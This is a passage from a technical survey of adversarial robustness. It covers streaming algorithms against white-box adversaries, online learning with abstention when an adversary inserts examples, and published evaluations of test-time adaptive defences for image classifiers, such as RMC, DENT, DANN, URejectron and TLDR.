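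The same proof settled an open question about learning. When an adversary picks both the points and their labels over T rounds and the learner can't abstain, the smallest possible regret is of order √(LT). Earlier upper bounds were larger by a factor of √(log T).

### Streams in which the adversary reads the memory

A streaming algorithm may store much more than a sample, including random numbers it drew at the start and uses throughout. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversary that can read everything the algorithm stores. Each round has three steps.

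1. The adversary chooses the next element of the stream, knowing every earlier element, memory state and coin toss.
2. The algorithm tosses fresh coins, updates its memory and gives an answer.
3. The adversary sees the answer, the new memory and the new coins.

This adversary sees everything except the algorithm's future coin tosses, and it wins if any answer is wrong. A deterministic algorithm that is always correct is still safe, so the interesting question is whether a randomised algorithm can succeed with less memory.

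Many standard algorithms fail against an adversary that can see their random choices. One example is a classic method for estimating F₂, the sum of the squares of all item counts, which measures how uneven a stream is. The method assigns each item a random sign, adds that sign to a counter whenever the item appears, and returns the square of the counter. If the stream does not depend on the signs, the estimate equals F₂ on average. But an adversary that can read the signs can pick one item with a plus and one with a minus and send each of them 1,000 times. The counter then ends at 0, so the estimate is 0, while F₂ is two million.

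Ajtai and colleagues show that, for a stream over N possible items, any algorithm that estimates F₂ to within a certain constant factor needs memory of order N against a white-box adversary with unlimited computing power. The same holds for other sums of powers of the counts, including the number of distinct items.

Communication problems give lower bounds on the memory a streaming algorithm needs against an adversary that can read its memory. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of a stream, and the algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 3/4 against such an adversary. Alice runs it on her half. The adversary could now read the memory and choose the worst continuation, so there must be at least one memory state from which the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 3/4 on every continuation. Alice finds such a state and sends it to Bob. He runs the algorithm from that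 state on his half with every possible outcome of the future coins, and takes the most common answer. This protocol is deterministic and always correct, so the algorithm's memory must be at least as large as the shortest message that a deterministic protocol can use. For many problems that message has to be long. To check whether two N-bit strings are equal, for example, Alice has to send about N bits.

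Some randomised algorithms still work against white-box adversaries. One of them finds "heavy hitters", the items that each make up more than a fraction ε of the stream. The best-known deterministic method, by Misra and Gries, uses memory of order (1/ε)(log T + log N) for a stream of length T with N possible items. Ajtai and colleagues reduce this to order (1/ε)(log N + log(1/ε)) + log log T, with a success probability of at least 3/4. Ignoring constants, for ε = 1%, a million possible items and a stream of 2⁶⁰ elements, their algorithm needs about 2,700 bits and the deterministic method about 8,000.

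Stoeckl (2022), in *Streaming algorithms for the missing item finding problem*, compares several adversaries on one task. After each element of a stream, the algorithm must name a number between 1 and N that has not yet appeared. Suppose N is 10¹² and the stream has a million elements. If the stream is fixed in advance, a number chosen at random at the start will almost certainly never appear in it. An adversary that sees the answers can submit each one as the next element, but the algorithm can take its answers from a secret random list and move to the next entry each time. An adversary that reads the list can submit the entries before the algorithm uses them.

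The algorithm could instead use fresh randomness for every answer. But without a record of the stream, it can't check whether the new number has already appeared, and over a million rounds it would make half a mistake on average. Stoeckl proves that to make errors extremely unlikely against a white-box adversary, the algorithm needs as much memory as a deterministic one, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the length of the stream. Against an adversary that sees only the answers, very little memory is enough for a stream of length √N, provided that the long random list doesn't count as memory.

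An algorithm with no secrets can still use less memory if the adversary's computing power is limited. Feng and Woodruff (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams*, consider streams that add to and subtract from N counts. If at most k counts are non-zero at the end, the algorithm must return them all, and otherwise it must report that there are too many. This takes memory of order N against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but their algorithm needs only about k, up to logarithmic factors, when that power is limited. It multiplies the vector of counts by a public random matrix and stores the short result. It later computes a candidate vector and accepts it only if multiplying it by the matrix gives the stored result. To make the algorithm accept a wrong candidate, an adversary would have to find a non-zero vector with small entries that the matrix maps to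 zero, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The matrix is too large to store, so Feng and Woodruff assume that everyone can read an endless public string of random bits. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (Feng, Jain and Woodruff, 2024) removes this assumption with tools from homomorphic encryption and makes each update much faster.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, a survey by Woodruff and Zhou (2026), describes streams without deletions as now well understood when adversaries see only the answers. A quantity such as F₂ can double only a limited number of times in such a stream, so an algorithm that rounds its answers rarely has to change them and reveals little about its random choices. Robustness then takes hardly more memory than the ordinary problem. Another method hides the random choices by adding noise to the answers,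 as in differential privacy.

Streams with deletions are much harder, because the answer can change in every round. The best ordinary algorithms for long streams of this kind are linear: they store the product of a matrix and the vector of counts. Woodruff and Zhou report that, for the main problems, any robust linear algorithm needs memory polynomial in N. Whether non-linear algorithms can do better is open. None of the methods that hide coins work against a white-box adversary, and cryptography remains the main tool in that setting.

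### Abstaining when an adversary inserts examples

A learner that receives examples one at a time also faces the tree-walking adversary, but it may be able to abstain. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the game that Blanchard and colleagues later studied. An adversary inserts examples into an honest stream, and the learner may abstain on the inserted ones without penalty. The learner sees the correct label after every round but isn't told which examples are honest.

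Goel and colleagues present this as an online counterpart of learning with a rewritten test set, for cases where the test examples don't arrive together. The learner can't look for suspicious clusters before it answers, but it learns from its mistakes, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating an example that caused an error after the learner has seen the correct label.

Thresholds become easy to learn again when the learner may abstain, despite their infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner abstains in the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example so far, and never makes a mistake outside it. It abstains on the n-th honest example only if that example is closer to the cut-off than all earlier honest examples on the same side, which happens with probability at most 2/n. Inserted examples can only shrink the gap. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore abstains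 on fewer than 20 honest examples on average, however many midpoints the adversary inserts.

For intervals this learner is too cautious, since it would abstain on almost every point as long as all labels are negative. It does better to answer "negative" for any point between two neighbouring negative examples. If that answer is wrong, the learner has found a point in the interval, and from then on such answers are always right. It therefore makes at most one mistake, and its false abstentions still grow only like log T.

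Goel and colleagues turn this trade into a general method for a learner that knows P. Like the later learner of Blanchard and colleagues, theirs measures its uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules shatter k fresh draws from P, starting with k = d. It abstains if at least 60% of this probability would remain whichever label were correct, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more of it.

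Once the probability falls below T^(−k), the learner moves on to sets of k − 1 points. After the last level, the remaining rules disagree only on a region of probability at most 1/T, and the learner abstains exactly on that region.

Honest examples rarely cause an abstention. The learner abstains only when many sets of k points would remain shattered whichever label the new example has, which means the rules shatter those k points together with the new one. But the learner moved to level k only after sets of k + 1 random points had become very unlikely to be shattered, so an honest example triggers an abstention with probability at most about 5/T per round. In total, the learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d honest examples on average, however many examples the adversary inserts.

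The learner can also reduce the probability of making any false abstentions to any chosen δ by lowering the thresholds at which it changes level. The bound on mistakes then becomes d² log(12Td/δ). The learner doesn't need to see the labels of examples on which it abstains, and the guarantee holds even if the adversary never settles on a target, as long as some rule in C fits all the labels it has given.

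All of this requires knowing P, because the learner has to work out how likely fresh draws are to be shattered. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues give a learner that does not need to know P. It estimates its uncertainty from the examples it has already seen, some of which the adversary may have inserted. Its mistakes and false abstentions together grow like √(T log T), or about 300 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

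## Experiments on classifiers that adapt to the test batch

The guarantees for rewritten test sets assume a class of limited VC dimension and a learner that can always find the best-fitting rule in it. Neural networks meet neither condition in practice, so only experiments can show whether adapting to the test batch helps them. In most experiments since 2020, defences that adapt in this way did well against standard attacks but lost most of their advantage once the attacker took the adaptation into account.

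### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their method on EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten letters. They used eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t), with 7,000 training images of each. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a small neural network, the same two classifiers as in the earlier query counts. The forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the network had an error rate of 1.3%.

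The first test set simulated a spammer's attack. The adversary queried the classifier on held-out images until it had found one error for each letter, which takes few queries at these error rates. It then made 3,000 near-copies of each of the eight misclassified images by changing the brightness of one pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256. The test set combined these 24,000 near-copies with 24,000 unmodified images. In the second test set, 24,000 capital versions of the same letters replaced the near-copies, to represent a change that nobody had designed.

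The learner was a one-round simplification of URejectron. It trained a single classifier, the discriminator, to tell training images from test images, rather than searching for pairs of rules, and rejected the images that looked most like test images. On both test sets, with a suitable threshold, it rejected few honest letters and made few errors on the images it accepted.

For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.81% on the test set with capitals and 76.78% on the one with near-copies. The second figure presumably covers only the near-copies. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the adversarial set, so if half of that set were honest images, its error rate on the images it accepted would have been about 66% even if it had accepted and misclassified every near-copy. Like any learner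 that fixes S in advance, it could not use the fact that the same eight images recurred.

The experiment was a weak test of the theory. The conference reviewer wanted Goldwasser and colleagues to run the full algorithm and called the one-round version the naive baseline. The reviewer also thought the adversary was too easy to beat, because a discriminator can spot thousands of near-copies of a few images, and suggested a harder test set made of blends of pairs of misclassified images.

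### A game for classifiers that retrain

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general game and much stronger attacks. One round of the game goes as follows.

1. The defender trains a network on honest, labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of honest test examples with their labels and changes each one within agreed limits.
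3. The defender receives the changed batch without labels and uses it to produce a new classifier.
4. A referee measures how well the new classifier labels the changed batch.

The attacker knows the training data, the first network and the method of adaptation, but not the random choices the defender makes after receiving the batch, such as the starting weights for retraining. This is the hidden-coin setting described earlier.

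The 2020 game is a special case. The agreed limits allow any change, the adaptation chooses only the set S and leaves the network h unchanged, and the referee separately reports the errors on the changed batch and the rejections of the original examples.

If the game has several rounds, it also matters whether the defender carries any state over from one batch to the next, such as its updated network, and whether the attacker can see that state. An attacker who can see it can attack the current network directly. Otherwise the attacker can only guess at the state, because the defender's random choices helped to produce it. Chen and colleagues kept the state hidden in their experiments, which favours the defender.

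The test examples can also arrive in one of two orders. In the natural order, the defender receives batches as they were drawn. In the adversarial order, the attacker collects a large pool of test examples and then chooses which to send together. All earlier evaluations used the natural order. Rejectron's error bound would apply under either order because it holds for every batch, but its bound on false rejections assumes that the true examples in each batch are a fresh sample from P.

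### Why the attack is a two-level problem

Against a fixed network, an attacker can compute how small changes to an image affect the network's output, make the most harmful change, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this, moving the image back within the allowed limits whenever a change takes it outside them. AutoAttack, the standard test for fixed networks, combines several attacks.

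If the network retrains on the attacked batch, every change to the batch also changes the network. The attacker wants the batch that causes the most errors, but the network making those errors is the solution to another optimisation problem, which depends on the batch. To evaluate a single candidate batch, the attacker has to simulate a whole training run. Calculating how to improve the batch is also hard, because the attacker would have to trace each pixel's effect through thousands of training steps. Because the defender makes random choices, a batch that fools one simulated network may not fool the real one.

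A simple approach is to attack the current network, simulate the defender's retraining on the resulting batch, attack the new network, and repeat. This process can cycle. Suppose batch A fools network 1, retraining on A produces network 2, batch B fools network 2, and retraining on B brings back network 1. Each batch fools the network it was built to attack but fails against the network retrained on it.

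Chen and colleagues therefore attack all the networks simulated so far at once, which they call a greedy model space attack. Attacks often transfer between networks, so a batch that fools every network in a varied collection has a good chance of fooling the one the defender will train.

### Robust accuracy before and after

Chen and colleagues tested three defences that let the classifier change its answers but not abstain. RMC (runtime masking and cleansing) takes one test image at a time and fine-tunes the network on the 1,024 stored training examples most similar to it. DENT (defensive entropy minimisation) adjusts a small set of scaling parameters to make the network's predictions on the batch more confident. DANN, an existing method for adapting to a new source of data that the team decided to try as a defence, trains a network whose internal features look the same for training and test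 images.

The attacker could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.3 in MNIST digits and 8/255 in CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly. The DENT row shows the most robust of seven networks.

| Defence | Images | Same network without adapting | Adapting, under AutoAttack | Adapting, under the strongest attack |
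|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary training | MNIST | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.5 |
| RMC, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.0 |
| RMC, adversarial training | MNIST | 87.7 | 95.7 | 58.8 |
| RMC, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| DENT, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 78.8 | 59.3 |
| DANN, ordinary training | MNIST | 0.0 | 97.6 | 6.2 |
| DANN, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 5.5 |

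RMC made adversarially trained networks less robust. When Chen and colleagues repeated the RMC experiment with five random seeds, the results hardly changed.

DENT's inventors had claimed gains of more than 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues reproduced gains of 21 to 27 points across the seven networks when they applied AutoAttack directly to DENT. Under the strongest attack on each network, the largest gain was 2.4 points, and one network did slightly worse with DENT than without it.

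The two-level attack was not always necessary. For DENT, PGD against the unadapted network worked about as well, as long as it searched for images that the network misclassified with high confidence. This is likely because DENT makes confident predictions more confident, so it reinforces such errors. For DANN, however, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% under the simple back-and-forth attack and 5.5% under the attack on the whole collection of networks.

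DENT did even worse when the attacker chose the order of the images. The attacker collected up to 256 images, sorted them by label and sent them in batches of 128, so that each batch contained only some of the ten classes. All seven networks then did worse with DENT than without it, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. DENT's objective also rewards predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. This is reasonable for a mixed batch, but it probably pushes the network towards wrong labels when half the classes are missing.

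### Why a failed neural URejectron does not refute the theorem

Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron on photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign. They trained a network on 63,000 images, and it classified 99.63% of a separate validation set correctly. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, they ran only one round, with a discriminator and a threshold. The test set consisted of 30,000 normal images and 30,000 attacked ones.

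URejectron worked as intended when the attacked images came from PGD, but it failed in two other cases. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, got past the discriminator and caused many errors, even though the attack targeted only the network. In the second case, the normal images were slightly brightened photographs. The network labelled 98.9% of these correctly, but the discriminator rejected them all.

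The theorem guarantees few errors only if the learner can find the pair of rules with the most disagreement. The network misclassified every Carlini–Wagner image, so if URejectron accepts them all, the network and the true rule disagree on accepted images that make up about half the test set. If the class contains both rules and they agree on the training data, an exact search over pairs would find at least that much disagreement and start another round of rejections. Training a discriminator by gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best pair, and stopping after the first of up to 1/ε rounds means that no later round can reject the images the first one accepted.

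The second proviso also fails. The network misclassified 0.1% of its training images, about 63 in total, so the weight of n + 1 rules out the true rule as a rival to the network, as it does when labels are wrong. An exact ERM would have made no training errors if the class contained the true rule.

The theorem allows the brightened photographs to be rejected, because it limits rejections only of examples drawn from P. None of the training images had this brightening, so a brightened test image counts as changed. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by much of the same team, acknowledges that this failure lies outside the guarantee. A filter that rejects every photograph taken on a sunny day would still be of little use to its users.

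Even an exact version would have had too little data to give a useful bound on rejections. With about 60,000 training and 60,000 test examples, the theorem's limit ε* is below 100% only for classes with a VC dimension under about 1,800. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows with its number of weights, and a network of this size has millions. If the VC dimension were one million, reducing ε* to 10% would take about seven billion training examples and as many test examples.

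The theorem therefore implies almost nothing about the neural version, and the experiments do little to test the theorem. They do show that the simplified algorithm's success on handwritten letters does not carry over to subtler attacks.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

One defence that held up was transductive adversarial training, in which the defender trains a new network after the batch arrives, using adversarial training and fresh random choices. Chen and colleagues simulated ten such networks, built a batch that fooled them as a group, and tested it on an eleventh. On CIFAR-10, the eleventh network labelled 54.1% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 45.3% for a fixed network with adversarial training. On MNIST, the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%.

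These gains depend on keeping the random coins secret, since an attacker who obtained the new network could presumably attack it as successfully as the fixed one. Using fresh coins for every batch requires training a new network each time, which on CIFAR-10 took 110 passes through the training data.

The test images seem to contribute little. The earlier paper by Chen and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.1% to 53.5% by combining adversarial training with a step that matched the network's features on training and test images. Plain retraining later reached about the same accuracy without the matching step.

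*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence by comparing networks trained with and without a term that makes predictions on the test batch stable under small changes. When the networks could not abstain, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.6% either way. On MNIST, it was 93.5% without the term and 90.0% with it.

The versions without the term are close to transductive adversarial training, and they again beat fixed networks, which scored 89.7% on MNIST and 44.8% on CIFAR-10. This supports the original finding, although the gains are somewhat smaller. The replication is not independent, because the original paper's five authors all worked on this one too, and its figures for transductive adversarial training itself (94.3% and 54.1%) come from the original paper.

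### Adding the option to reject

Palumbo and colleagues ask whether a network that adapts to the batch would do better if it could also abstain, as Rejectron does. Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues, they limit the attacker to moving each example by at most a distance r. They count rejecting a changed example as a success, and count an error when the classifier rejects an unchanged example or accepts any example and mislabels it.

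The theoretical learner looks for a classifier h that fits the training data and is stable near the test examples, and then rejects every test example that lies within r/3 of a point with a different label. This works if h correctly labels the point one third of the way from an original example to its changed version, and gives the same label to everything within r/3 of that intermediate point. The changed example is at most 2r/3 from the intermediate point, so the regions within r/3 of each point touch. If h is also constant on the region around the changed example, its label there must be correct. Otherwise the learner rejects the example, so it makes no error in either case. An example that the attacker left alone coincides with the intermediate point, so the learner accepts it and labels it correctly.

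The resulting error bound has the form d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of the √(d/n) for unrestricted changes. It assumes that some rule in the class stays correct when every example moves by up to 2r/3. This doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, which requires an adversary that can replace examples freely. However, the learner has access only to the changed examples, so it can't locate the intermediate points and must require stability everywhere they could be. There may be no classifier this stable, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

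Their practical version, TLDR, retrains a network on the training data and the test batch with fresh randomness. It then uses PGD to check whether a small change to a test image would alter the label the network gives it, and rejects the image if so. To test TLDR, Palumbo and colleagues adapted the greedy model space attack to look for images that the network misclassifies but that are far enough from its decision boundary for TLDR to accept. The attack leaves an image unchanged if the classifier seems likely to misclassify or reject the original.

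Under this attack, TLDR had a robust accuracy of 97.2% on MNIST and 73.9% on CIFAR-10. A fixed network with adversarial training and the option to reject had 96.8% and 63.4%. URejectron, which Palumbo and colleagues attacked with a method designed for it, had 72.1% and 14.5%. On CIFAR-10, its best threshold rejected nothing, and the others gave a robust accuracy close to zero.

Palumbo and colleagues compare the 73.9% with 66.6%, the best known result for classifiers that must always answer. This comparison favours TLDR, because its score counts rejected changed images as successes. TLDR rejected 20.8% of all images, so it may have labelled as few as 53.1% correctly, about the same as transductive adversarial training. The fixed network that could reject is a more informative comparison. It rejected 38.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and still scored ten points lower. On MNIST, the fixed network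 rejected 85.2% of the images, so its 96.8% score is weak evidence of how well it labels digits.

The choice of attack mattered here too. On CIFAR-10, TLDR scored 75.6% against AutoAttack aimed at a stand-in network that the attacker had trained, 85.3% against the greedy attack without any allowance for rejection, and 73.9% against the full attack. Someone may yet find a stronger attack, so these figures are upper limits on the true robustness.

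### Other defences that adapt at test time

Many defences adapt to each input separately. Some purify an image before classifying it, for example by adding noise and having a generative model remove it, and others adjust the network. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine such defences with attackers that knew everything except the outcomes of the random choices. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and none was significantly better than the best fixed networks. Four made the underlying network weaker. Classifying an image also took between 2 and 518 times as long with the defences.

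One purification method fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%, and another from 51.0% to 3.7%. Both still improved on their underlying networks, which had no robustness.

In one case, Croce and colleagues found a flaw in the original test. The inventors had run AutoAttack on a robust fixed network and passed the resulting images to their defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the network is already wrong, so most of the images the defence received were unmodified. The defence scored 60.9% on these images. When Croce and colleagues attacked every image, it scored 52.2%, below the fixed network's 53.9%.

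Purification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, has proved hard to evaluate because its output is random. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes concerns that this randomness gives a false sense of robustness, and cites an earlier re-evaluation that found robust accuracy of about 47% when the attack averaged over the randomness and used full gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attempts to attack such a defence. The first left accuracy at 69% and did no more harm than random noise. The second, against a weaker version with nine diffusion steps, lowered estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Some of the errors may not be due to the attack, because the random purification sometimes spoils an image the classifier would otherwise have got right.

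Recent work often protects CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, but evaluations differ in what the attacker knows. *ATAC* (2025) argues that a proper evaluation must include attacks designed for the defence, and tests its own method against two attacks built with knowledge of its threshold, step size and other components. In *Beyond False Stability* (2026), the attacker knows CLIP but does not know about the defence. The paper calls this the standard white-box setting, though the attacker knows much less than the white-box adversary of learning theory. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) extends its attack from 10 steps to 100 and finds that the defence keeps its advantage. This rules out one weakness of the test, but a longer attack does not by itself take account of the defence.

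Another defence, SAFER, protects methods that keep updating a network as test data arrive. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests it with images designed to fool a separate network. Tent's accuracy, for example, fell to 5.0% under PGD and 2.7% under AutoAttack, but stayed at about 73% under both when SAFER was added. The paper limits its claims to attackers of this kind and describes a fully adaptive attacker that knows the defence as an open challenge.
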